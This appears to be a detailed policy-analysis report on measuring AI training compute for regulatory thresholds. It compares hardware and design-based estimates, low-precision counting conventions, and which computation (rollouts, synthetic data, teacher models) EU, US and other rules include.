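The peak cancels, and chips × seconds × tokens per second per chip equals the total number of tokens. This leaves tokens × FLOP per token, which is the design-based calculation. A hardware estimate that uses MFU can therefore reveal an inconsistency between the reported hours, speed and number of tokens, but not a mistake in the FLOP per token, because both methods use the same value for it.

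Counters built into the chip avoid this problem. Pedersen and colleagues take the share of clock cycles in which the matrix units were active and adjust it for the chip's actual clock speed, so their method needs no information about the model. They compared the result with the MFU that training software had reported for 608 jobs on H100s. The averages were 25.0% and 25.1%, but the two figures for the same job differed by about six percentage points on average.

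The difference was much larger for one 288-chip job, where the software reported an MFU of 54% and the counters showed 26%. The model was a mixture of experts that compressed each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before passing it to the experts, but the software had counted the experts' work as if they received all 2,048. Correcting the formula lowered the MFU to 18%, so the original design-based count was about three times the corrected one.

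Counters can overstate training FLOP because they include every operation the matrix units perform. The chips process matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill incomplete blocks with zeros. In tests on large matrices, this padding added 2% to 5% to the count on average, and up to 12%. Counters also include recomputation, which can add much more.

### What recomputation adds

During the forward pass, the computer normally stores each layer's intermediate results, called activations, because the backward pass needs them. To save memory, a developer can discard them and recalculate them when the backward pass reaches that layer.

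Recomputing all the activations means repeating the forward pass, which adds two operations per parameter per token. The chips therefore perform about 8ND operations instead of 6ND, or 33% more. In such a run, an MFU of 30% corresponds to an HFU of 40%.

The Commission's guidelines exclude recomputation from the total, so the correct figure for this run is 6ND. A provider who relied on hardware counters would report 8ND, which is 33% too high. The provider would still comply with the 30% error margin, but with little room for any other error, because the guidelines define the margin as a share of the *reported* estimate and the extra 2ND is 25% of 8ND.

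Full recomputation is the extreme case. *Reducing Activation Recomputation* describes a selective method that mainly repeats the attention step, where storing the activations takes a lot of memory but recalculating them takes relatively little work. It increases the operations by a factor of roughly

1 + context ÷ (6 × width)

For a model with the width of Llama 3 405B and a context of 8,192 tokens, that adds about 8%. The correction can therefore range from almost nothing to a third, so a regulator needs to know what the developer recomputed before subtracting a correction.

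### DeepSeek-V3 calculated both ways

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains enough information for both methods. The model has 37 billion active parameters and processed 14.8 trillion tokens in pre-training, so the design formula gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip with the same 16-bit peak as the H100. DeepSeek ran most of the matrix multiplications in 8-bit precision, so an outsider might reasonably use the 8-bit peak of 1,978 trillion FLOP/s, along with the Commission's 50%:

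(2.664 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (1,978 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

This is nearly three times the first figure. Adding the hours for long-context training and post-training brings the total to 9.9×10^24 FLOP, about 1% below the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

The hours are the same in any hardware estimate, so the difference must come mostly from the assumed speed. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which DeepSeek published later, confirms this. It reports a measured speed of 385 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which is 39% of the 16-bit peak but only 19% of the 8-bit peak. Its more detailed design-based figure is about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion from the simple formula. Attention probably accounts for most of that difference.

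| Calculation for DeepSeek-V3's pre-training | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6ND with active parameters | 3.3×10^24 |
| 250 billion FLOP per token × 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.7×10^24 |
| Chip hours × 385 trillion FLOP/s, measured | 3.7×10^24 |
| Chip hours × 432 trillion FLOP/s, measured, counting attention to later tokens | 4.1×10^24 |
| Chip hours × 50% of the 16-bit peak | 4.7×10^24 |
| Chip hours × 50% of the 8-bit peak | 9.5×10^24 |

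The exact agreement at 3.7×10^24 FLOP is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 385 trillion is itself a model FLOP figure. Zhao and colleagues report that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, which at 250 billion FLOP per token is 385 trillion FLOP/s per chip. The comparison does confirm the number of chip hours. At that daily rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take about 54 days, or 2.67 million chip hours, almost exactly the figure in the technical report.

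### Utilisation can decide a model's legal status

Assuming 50% utilisation can put a model on the wrong side of a compute threshold. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, estimates the training compute at 6.74×10^24 FLOP and the main run at around 6 million GPU hours. At 50% of the H100's peak, those hours would give 1.07×10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The published total implies a utilisation of about 32%.

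The same thing happens at the lower threshold. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, use the hardware method to classify their Italian model under the AI Act. They measured a utilisation of 21% in pre-training, 14% in long-context training and 8% in the next stage, and arrived at 5.7×10^22 FLOP for about 250,000 A100 hours. With 50% throughout, the total would be 1.4×10^23, above the Commission's indicative threshold for general-purpose models instead of below it. (The developers consider the model general-purpose anyway.)

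The EngGPT2 figures also show why one average utilisation may not suit every stage of training. Utilisation in post-training stayed well below 10%, since generating text and working in small batches leave the chips idle much of the time. This hardly affects the total for EngGPT2, because post-training took under 2% of the hours. But if a developer spends half its hours on reinforcement learning, applying the pre-training utilisation to all of them could overstate total FLOP considerably.

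U also has to cover the same period as L. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for steady pre-training, but an average of 18% when the slow steps after each restart are included. Multiplying the 21% by the whole duration would overstate the total by about a sixth. The overstatement could be larger for Apertus. Its developers estimate that repeating the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips with overheads included, or 8.8 million GPU hours rather than 6 million. Applying the 32% to those hours would raise the count by nearly half, to about 9.9×10^24 FLOP.

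### How far the two methods agree

Heim and co-authors compared the two methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough information to use both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The R², which measures how closely one set of estimates follows the other, was 0.897 out of 1.

Their study treats this as good agreement, and it is good enough for deciding whether a model is nearer 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP. But a high R² is fairly easy to get when the models range over several orders of magnitude, as collections of AI models usually do, and it doesn't rule out individual errors of a factor of two. The standard deviation suggests that such errors are not rare. The comparison also covers only unusually open developers. If some of the hardware estimates relied on published MFU, part of the agreement results from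 the method itself.

The study proposes that providers report both estimates and that regulators compare their average with the threshold. It is inconsistent about which average to use, with the geometric mean in the main text and the harmonic mean in the annex. If the lower estimate is a and the higher is 1.4a, they come to

geometric: √(a × 1.4a) ≈ 1.18a

harmonic: 2 ÷ (1/a + 1/1.4a) ≈ 1.17a

The geometric and harmonic means differ by just over 1%, which would rarely matter but could decide a borderline case. For example, estimates of 8.5×10^24 and 1.19×10^25 FLOP have a geometric mean slightly above 10^25 and a harmonic mean slightly below it.

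Averaging the two estimates is the weaker part of the proposal. It makes sense if both are about equally reliable and their errors tend to cancel. For DeepSeek-V3, the geometric mean of 3.3×10^24 and 9.5×10^24 FLOP is 5.6×10^24, about 50% above the best available figure, because averaging gives a bad guess about utilisation the same weight as a sound calculation. Heim and co-authors also suggest looking more closely when the estimates differ widely, which seems the better use of them.

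### Why regulators might prefer hardware figures

Despite these problems, Heim and co-authors mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation. It needs only a few numbers, and it lets developers keep the model's design and the size of the dataset confidential. It also works the same way for any training technique. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used far more computation to search for good moves than to update its parameters. An estimate based on chip hours includes that search automatically, but a formula leaves it out unless someone adds a term for it.

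The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, instead leans toward the design formula, which it calls "more precise and often preferable". The two positions are partly compatible, since a developer knows its model's design and a regulator may not.

Hardware figures can also give a firm upper limit, because utilisation can't exceed 100%. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters continued the training of an open model on at most 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips, in a final run of three weeks. If each chip can do 2.5×10^15 16-bit operations per second, the peak for the closely related GB200 system, the run can't have exceeded 1.7×10^24 FLOP. Even at the 4-bit peak, the limit would be 6.7×10^24 FLOP. So we can tell, without knowing the model's design, that the final run added less than 10^25 FLOP to the compute used to train the original model.

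The hardware method cannot separate different kinds of work on the same chip. Heim and co-authors note that current tools can't measure utilisation for each process when several share a GPU. If a chip trains a model in 16-bit precision while generating text in 8-bit, the logs show only the combined activity. For such cases they advise using the chip's peak performance at the lowest precision, though they acknowledge that this may overstate the total. The alternative is to run counted and uncounted work on separate chips, which can slow training by adding communication between the chips.

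For this reason they advise against any definition of training compute that excludes particular techniques. But the Commission's guidelines exclude several, including recomputation, so a provider that knows only its total chip hours must either over-report or use the model's design to work out what to subtract. The method also misses computation on other companies' hardware, for example when a developer pays for access to a closed model and uses its answers in training.

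## Whether low-precision operations should count the same

Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes far less circuitry and energy than multiplying two 32-bit numbers, but each multiplication is one operation. 6ND therefore gives the same total regardless of number format. The format still changes training time and cost, because it affects a chip's peak speed. European rules on AI models ignore precision, while American export controls on AI chips correct for it. The better approach for a compute threshold depends largely on how much performance a model loses when trained at lower precision, which developers have tested directly.

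### Number formats from 32 bits to 4

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a mantissa that holds its digits. A 32-bit number holds about seven decimal digits. BF16, a common 16-bit format for training language models, covers the same range of sizes with only two or three digits. A 4-bit floating-point number can take 15 values: zero, and 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 with either sign. Integer formats differ in that their values are evenly spaced.

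Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) explains how a model can learn with so few values. The NVFP4 format groups numbers into blocks of 16, and each block has its own 8-bit scale factor. If the largest number in a block is 0.03, a scale factor of 0.005 lets the chip store it as 6. The developers also round some numbers up or down at random during the backward pass. A value of 2.4 becomes 2 60% of the time and 3 the other 40%, so the errors tend to cancel out.

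As a rule of thumb, halving the bits per number roughly doubles a chip's speed, because the same connections can carry twice as many numbers and the circuits that multiply them are smaller. On Nvidia's GB200, 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 16-bit and 4-bit is four times as fast, but 6-bit is no faster than 8-bit. On the newer GB300, 4-bit is six times as fast as 16-bit.

Lower precision speeds up training much less than the peak figures suggest, partly because developers keep some of the work in higher precision. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained with 4-bit numbers for most of its large matrix multiplications. Training was only about 20% faster than with 16-bit numbers.

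### Equal counting and bit weighting

Under the European Commission's guidelines, every operation counts once, "independently of floating-point precision". A run of 1.6×10^25 operations is therefore over the 10^25 threshold whether it used 32-bit or 4-bit numbers.

American export controls weight operations by their length. They use a measure called Total Processing Performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as

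TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-adds per second, and the 2 converts multiply-adds into single operations. For Nvidia's H100, the calculation at two precisions is

16-bit: 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824

8-bit: 2 × 989 × 8 = 15,824

The products match because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Export controls cover data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some slower ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) still uses the measure, allowing case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 if they also meet a limit on memory speed.

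For some chips, the product of speed and bit length is not exactly the same at every precision. The GB300 does 4-bit arithmetic six times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so its product is one and a half times as large at 4 bits as at 16 bits.

TPP measures a chip's speed, but a regulator could apply the same weighting to a training total:

16-bit equivalents = operations × bits ÷ 16

If a developer performs all 1.6×10^25 operations on 8-bit numbers, the weighted total is 8×10^24, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25. A run that used only 4-bit numbers could reach almost 4×10^25 operations and still stay below the threshold. A rule of this kind also has to specify its reference format, because every 16-bit run would count for half as much if the reference were 32-bit instead of 16-bit.

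Some American rules refer to "integer or floating-point operations", as Executive Order 14110 did, but don't specify a bit length. Read literally, they count a 4-bit integer addition the same as a 32-bit floating-point multiplication. TPP also covers integer arithmetic, but weights operations by bit length.

### Training the same model at different precisions

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Heim and co-authors support equal counting by claiming that, at the same total FLOP, a model trained in 32-bit precision performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit. They cite no experiment for this, and most developers now care more about 8-bit and 4-bit training. The best test is to train the same model twice on the same number of tokens, changing only the number format, so that both runs have the same FLOP count. Researchers usually compare such runs by their loss, which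 measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, did this systematically with 465 training runs. The models were small, mostly between 30 million and 220 million parameters, and saw at most 26 billion tokens. Their main finding was that low precision acts like a reduction in the number of parameters:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

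P is the number of bits and γ is a constant fitted to the results. The expression in brackets is cubed because rounding separately affects the parameters, the intermediate results and the stored values that attention uses. As P increases, this expression approaches 1, so each extra bit matters less than the one before. Going from 32 bits to 16 should make almost no difference, which fits the claim by Heim and co-authors. Kumar and colleagues estimate that a model using fewer than 4 bits would need more than four times as many parameters to make up for the loss of precision.

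They also asked which precision gives the best model for a fixed amount of compute, measured as 6NDP/16, which is 6ND with bit weighting. They found that 7 to 8 bits was best. This counts against bit weighting as a guide to capability, because if it worked well for that purpose, models with the same weighted total would be about equally good at any precision. Instead, a developer could get a better model from the same weighted total by switching from 16 bits to 8.

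The exact numbers from this study are less reliable than the pattern. Kumar and colleagues fitted their formula to integer formats, rounded numbers only in the forward pass, and simulated the low precision in software. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that a formula of this type fitted low-precision floating-point training poorly. *QuEST* (2025), which used a better rounding method, kept training stable even with 1-bit numbers and found the best trade-off at about 4 bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) still uses the general idea, treating low precision as a smaller effective parameter count, with diminishing returns from each added bit.

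The best-known tests of 8-bit training at a realistic scale come from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. DeepSeek trained two mixture-of-experts models, with about 16 billion and 230 billion total parameters, on roughly a trillion tokens each. The loss in 8-bit training stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit loss, a difference DeepSeek considered within the normal variation between runs.

Four-bit training raises the loss more. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once mostly in 4-bit and once mostly in 8-bit. The 4-bit loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run, but the gap grew to slightly over 1.5% by the end. Test scores hardly differed. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model got 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model was about three points worse at coding, which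 Nvidia thought might be noise.

Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, make that explanation more plausible. They trained models three times with the same settings, and the coding scores varied by about 6%, while the loss varied by less than 0.07%. With their improved 4-bit method, the final loss was less than 1.2% above that of the 16-bit version for an 8-billion-parameter model, and less than 0.81% above it for a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts. These gaps are small, but they are more than ten times the variation in loss between runs, so random variation is unlikely to explain them.

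The largest model in this group is Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which has 55 billion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, mostly in 4-bit. For comparison, Nvidia switched copies of the partly trained model to 16 bits at three points and trained each for another 74 billion tokens, rather than training a second model entirely in 16 bits. The 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of the 16-bit copies. The gap with a model trained entirely in 16 bits could be larger, since each copy had already done nearly all its training in 4-bit.

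| Test | Formats compared | Model size | Tokens | Extra loss at lower precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3's tests | 8-bit and 16-bit | 16 and 230 billion total | About 1 trillion | Under 0.25% |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 4-bit and 8-bit | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Just over 1.5% at the end |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 4-bit and 16-bit | 8 billion | 1 trillion | About 1.5% |
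| Agrusa and colleagues | 4-bit and 16-bit | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 4-bit and 16-bit | 30 billion total, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | Under 0.81% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 4-bit and short 16-bit branches | 550 billion total, 55 billion active | 20 trillion, with branches of 74 billion | Under 0.4% on average |

All of the 4-bit runs kept some calculations in higher precision. Nvidia's method keeps about 15% of the layers in 16-bit, along with the attention calculations. When Agrusa and colleagues used 4-bit numbers in every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that, in otherwise identical models, 4-bit training also rounded about three times as many parameter corrections to zero. Training nevertheless remained stable for 25 trillion tokens.

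### How much a 4-bit operation is worth

Closing a 1% loss gap can take a lot of compute. Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model in both NVFP4 and MXFP4, another 4-bit format with larger blocks and coarser scale factors. MXFP4's final loss was about 2.5% higher than that of 16-bit training, compared with 1.5% for NVFP4. Closing the gap of about one percentage point between the two formats took 36% more tokens with MXFP4, and therefore about 36% more training compute.

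Agrusa and colleagues used the same model design and number of tokens, so the rate should carry over reasonably well. Closing a 1.2% gap would then take about 45% more tokens (1.36^1.2 ≈ 1.45), which makes an average operation in the 4-bit run worth about 0.7 of a 16-bit operation. Equal counting gives it a weight of 1, which overstates this run by about 45%. Bit weighting gives it about 0.36, if 85% of the operations use 4 bits and the rest use 16, which understates the run by almost half.

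That is closer than advocates of equal counting might like, but other cases favour them more clearly. At 8 bits, DeepSeek's 0.25% is equivalent to about 8% more compute at the same exchange rate, whereas bit weighting would halve the total. Developers can also recover much of the 4-bit loss by finishing in higher precision, as Nvidia found when it switched to 16 bits for the last part of training. The training plan for *Dory1.0-4B* took this approach, with 4.5 trillion tokens in 4-bit and about 1.5 trillion in 16-bit.

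A weight based only on bit length also cannot account for differences between formats of the same length. MXFP4 and NVFP4 are both 4-bit formats, and Nvidia's chips run them at the same speed, but one needed over a third more training than the other to reach the same loss.

These tests therefore support Heim and co-authors' claim about 8-bit training. For 4-bit training, "marginal" is a better description of the difference in test scores than of the extra compute needed to match the 16-bit loss.

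### The figure of 0.16ND for one-bit models

BitNet is a 2023 design for language models whose parameters are each either +1 or −1. Heim and co-authors suggest that the coefficient in 6ND could fall to as little as 0.16 for large models of this type. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would count as 3.6×10^24 FLOP under the usual formula, but as 9.6×10^22 under 0.16ND, just below the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models.

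The study derives the 0.16 from energy use. In the figures it uses, a multiplication and an addition together take 7.66 units of energy in an ordinary 16-bit model and 0.20 in BitNet, a ratio of 38.3. The study divides 6 by 38.3 to get 0.16. But using less energy per operation does not reduce the number of operations, so the 0.16 figure is inconsistent with the recommendation in the same section to count "actual operations performed".

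Energy is also a poor basis for a legal formula because it depends on the chip and the size of the model. The study reports energy savings of 8.8 to 38.8 times, and dividing 6 by those figures would give coefficients from 0.68 down to 0.15.

The calculation has a second error. The study's footnote describes 0.16ND as an estimate of inference compute, the compute for running a finished model, so the calculation should have started from the 2ND of a forward pass, not 6ND. Training also includes a backward pass, which takes 4ND. Kumar and colleagues say that developers of such models don't usually round the numbers in the backward pass, and cite a close relative of BitNet as an example. Training would therefore still take 4ND even if the forward pass took no compute.

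Counting operations gives a much smaller reduction. Multiplying by +1 or −1 only keeps or flips a sign, so each parameter in the forward pass arguably needs an addition but no multiplication, which lowers the coefficient from 6 to 5. If a future design used one-bit parameters in both passes and removed every multiplication, the coefficient would still be about 3. Even weighting operations by bits would give 0.375, and only if every number in the calculation had a single bit.

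If the remaining additions use integers, the EU total might leave them out altogether, since the AI Act covers only floating-point operations.

### Choosing a convention

Equal counting is the better choice for a threshold meant to reflect capability, at least for 8-bit and 16-bit training. It is simple, and a developer can't halve its reported total by switching to a format that produces nearly the same model. But if developers begin to train large models with one or two bits throughout, equal counting may overstate what those models can do.

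The case for bit weighting has more to do with cost and inspection. A compute threshold is partly meant to exempt smaller companies. If all operations count equally, each move to shorter numbers makes the threshold cheaper to reach, because 10^25 operations take about half as many chip hours in 8-bit as in 16-bit at the same utilisation. A weighted threshold would stay closer to a fixed amount of hardware and be easier to check from outside. An inspector who knows how many H100s a company used, for how long and at what utilisation could calculate the weighted total without knowing whether the chips worked in 8-bit or 16-bit. For DeepSeek-V3, weighting would remove the factor of two between the estimates based on the two peak speeds.

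These advantages are smaller in practice than in theory. The 20% speed-up for *Dory1.0-4B* means 4-bit training still took about 83% of the chip time it would otherwise have needed, yet bit weighting would cut the count for its 4-bit operations by 75%. The weighted total would then understate chip time as well as capability.

A developer could avoid choosing between the two by recording its operations separately for each format. Suppose a run consists of 3×10^24 operations in 16-bit and 1.7×10^25 in 4-bit. The equal count is 2×10^25, twice the EU threshold. The weighted total is

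(3 × 10^24) + (1.7 × 10^25) × 4/16 ≈ 7.3 × 10^24

which is below it. Someone who has only one of these totals can't calculate the other, but the record by format gives both. It would also let a regulator change the weights later, as better evidence on 4-bit training appears, without asking companies to recount old runs.

The extra work should be modest, since developers choose the format for each part of the model before training. But they would need a common rule for what counts as a 4-bit operation. In NVFP4, each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number, and the chip adds the products in 32-bit precision. The simplest rule would be to record the format of the numbers the chip multiplies and list integer and floating-point operations separately.

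## Which computation counts towards the total

A developer can count every operation correctly and still not know which operations belong in the total. Building a large model takes much more computation than the final training run alone. Another model may generate some of the training data, some runs fail, and in reinforcement learning the model has to generate attempts at a task before it can learn from them. Regulators, researchers and companies have written several sets of rules on what to include, and these rules can give totals that differ by a factor of five for the same model.

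### One model, four totals

Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. This takes 9.0×10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula. Recomputing all the activations adds another 2ND, or 3×10^24 FLOP.

A teacher with 200 billion active parameters wrote 3 trillion of the tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, this took

2 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

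The company keeps this synthetic data private. It trained the teacher model itself, using 3×10^25 FLOP, and never released it. In reinforcement learning, the new model generates a trillion tokens of rollouts, which takes 2×10^23 FLOP, and then trains on all of them, which takes another 6×10^23 FLOP. The company also used 5×10^24 FLOP on failed runs.

The narrowest count includes only the computation that updates the model's parameters. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Heim and co-authors would add the computation used to generate rollouts. The European Commission's guidelines also include that used to generate private synthetic data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes the broadest count, which includes all the computation that went into the project, with a few exemptions.

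| Computation | FLOP | Updates only | Heim and co-authors | EU guidelines | All upstream work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.0×10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | 6×10^23 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rollouts | 2×10^23 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private synthetic data | 1.2×10^24 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Teacher's training | 3×10^25 | No | No | No | Yes |
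| Failed runs | 5×10^24 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Recomputation | 3×10^24 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Total | | 9.6×10^24 | 9.8×10^24 | 1.1×10^25 | 4.9×10^25 |

The model is just below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP by two of these counts, just above it by another, and at almost five times the threshold by the broadest. The broadest count is still less than half of California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

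### What each set of rules includes

The Frontier Model Forum's brief excludes recomputation and discarded versions of a model. It doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher models, rollouts or reward models (models that score rollouts during reinforcement learning). Casper and colleagues interpret the brief as counting only the model's own end-to-end training, which would give about 9.6×10^24 FLOP for the invented model.

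The European Commission defines training compute differently for two thresholds. A provider counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" when deciding whether a model passes the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models, but counts cumulative compute for the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Cumulative compute, a term from recital 111 in the AI Act's preamble, includes compute used for activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions.

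The two definitions are easy to confuse, and the Commission's own FAQ describes both thresholds in terms of cumulative compute. If a model took 7×10^22 FLOP to train and its developer used another 5×10^22 FLOP to generate private data, the total is 7×10^22 under the guidelines' definition for the lower threshold, but 1.2×10^23 under the FAQ's wording.

Heim and co-authors count computation towards the total if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it.

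The 20% allowance creates a risk of under-reporting. Heim and co-authors chose it because it is slightly larger than the average disagreement between hardware-based and design-based estimates. But those estimates can be too high or too low, while leaving out operations always lowers the total. If developers could omit up to 20% of operations from the reported figure as well as from the detailed records, a model with a true total of almost 1.25×10^25 FLOP could be reported as below 10^25.

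Casper and colleagues propose seven principles:

1. Count all the compute and money that a developer spends on a project, including work upstream of the final model.
2. Exclude the cost of producing open resources that already existed and that the developer got for free.
3. Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, if it doesn't also make the model more capable.
4. Accept reasonable estimates when exact figures are impractical.
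5. Require an itemised report that auditors can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that crossing either one triggers the rules.
7. Update the thresholds and accounting standards regularly, for example every three or six months.

The separate cost threshold is meant to stop developers from switching between machine-written data, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute, and human-written data, which is expensive but takes none.

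American definitions are less detailed. According to an Epoch AI essay written with Google DeepMind staff, the usual method under Executive Order 14110 was to add pre-training and post-training compute, excluding synthetic data generation. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The vetoed SB 1047 had a second threshold for further development of a model it already covered.

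| Computation | Frontier Model Forum | EU guidelines (10^25 threshold) | Heim and co-authors | Casper and colleagues | US rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Not mentioned | Yes, if private | No, if reusable | Yes, unless already open | No under the executive order |
| Teacher training | Not mentioned | No | No, for a frozen teacher | Yes, unless already open | No under the executive order |
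| Reward models | Not mentioned | Training them: no | Running them: yes; training them: usually no | Yes (implied) | No under the executive order |
| Rollouts | Not mentioned | Yes (implied) | Yes | Yes (implied) | Unclear |
| Failed runs | No | No | No | Yes | Not specified |
| Recomputation | No | No | Appears in the hardware estimate | Yes | Not specified |
| Safety training | Not mentioned | Yes (implied) | Yes | No, if it adds no capability | Yes, as post-training |
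| Merged weights | Yes, if trained together afterwards | Yes | Yes, with any shared base counted once | Yes, unless already open (implied) | Not specified |
| Open upstream models | Not mentioned | Yes, if the new model uses their weights | Largest one only | No, except the developer's own recent releases | Unclear |
| Later fine-tuning | Report only the best variant in each period | Yes; separate test for other companies | Yes | Left to regulators | Yes in SB 53; separate threshold in SB 1047 |

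### Rollouts and synthetic data

Counting only parameter updates can leave out most of the computation used in training, as it would for AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go through self-play. Heim and co-authors put the search for each move at about 5.4×10^13 FLOP and training on the result at about 10^11, so a count of parameter updates would leave out 99.8% of the total.

They include the search because the program's current state determined which positions it explored, and those positions would be much less useful for training a different model. Reinforcement learning for language models has the same structure, with rollouts in place of games.

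Rollouts add only 2% to the invented model's total because the developer trains on every token it generates, and generating a token takes a third as much computation as training on it. If the developer trained on only one rollout in ten, generation would take 2×10^24 FLOP for the same amount of training. The total under the rule of Heim and co-authors would rise from 9.8×10^24 to 1.16×10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold.

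They would exclude the computation used to generate most synthetic data, because a developer can reuse the data to train other models, just like human-written text. They add that auditors can't easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model wrote it. But they acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation. Following the recital instead of their general rule raises the invented model's total from 9.8×10^24 to 1.1×10^25 FLOP.

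Reusability is a rather weak basis for the distinction. A strong Go program's games would presumably help train other Go programs too. A developer could also generate rollouts with a saved copy of its model, store the best ones and call them a dataset. The computation and the effect on the final model could be much the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

The study also treats teacher models inconsistently. One passage excludes reusable synthetic data, while another includes the inference compute of a frozen teacher. The hypothetical teacher is frozen and writes reusable text, so both passages apply to it. Counting its inference would raise the total from 9.8×10^24 to 1.1×10^25 FLOP.

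The European Commission's rule depends instead on whether the data is public. A provider must count the forward passes that generated private data, but not those that generated publicly accessible data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. This rule is easier to check, but publishing the 3 trillion tokens might bring the invented model's total back down to 9.8×10^24. The release would benefit other developers, but the model would be as capable as before. To close a similar loophole in their own rules, Casper and colleagues suggest still counting resources that the same developer released within, say, six months before development began.

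The Commission also counts the compute used to generate samples that the provider rejects. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, since it needed them to find those 10. But the guidelines exclude failed experiments in generating synthetic data, so a provider would count a whole batch if it kept one sample in a thousand, and none of it if it discarded everything. This is logical, because discarded experiments contribute no training data, but inspectors would need to know what happened to each batch.

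Generating synthetic data can account for a large part of the total. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, but considers this a fairly extreme case. Epoch AI also notes that Kimi K2's developers used models to create whole practice environments, including tools, tasks and scoring rubrics. The Commission's general rule would probably include the compute used to create such environments, although the guidelines don't mention it.

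### The distillation gap

The largest item in the invented model's compute budget is the teacher's training, at 3×10^25 FLOP. The final EU guidelines exclude it. Casper and colleagues report that an earlier draft would have counted teacher models, and they consider excluding them the most important loophole to close.

Distillation can transfer a lot of capability with little compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters. Training DistilBERT took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT, so counting the teacher's training compute as well would make DistilBERT's total about 34 times as large. Under a rule that ignores teachers, a company could train one very large model for internal use and sell a series of distilled models, each below the threshold.

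Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 as a more recent example. Its developers distilled some of its abilities from DeepSeek-R1, but the widely quoted $6 million training budget excludes the cost of training R1.

DeepSeek's models also show why the teacher's compute is hard to assign. DeepSeek made the released version of R1 by further training V3's base model, so adding R1's full total to V3's would count V3's pre-training twice. The European Commission avoids this double counting by excluding the teacher's training compute, even when the teacher and the new model are the same. The original pre-training still counts once, because it updated the new model's parameters.

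A teacher model can also have many students. If the hypothetical teacher had ten, counting its training in full for each would count the same 3×10^25 FLOP ten times, for a total of 3×10^26. Dividing the compute equally would add only 3×10^24 FLOP to each student's total, but that share would shrink whenever the company trained another student. Neither method is much help in judging how capable a particular student is.

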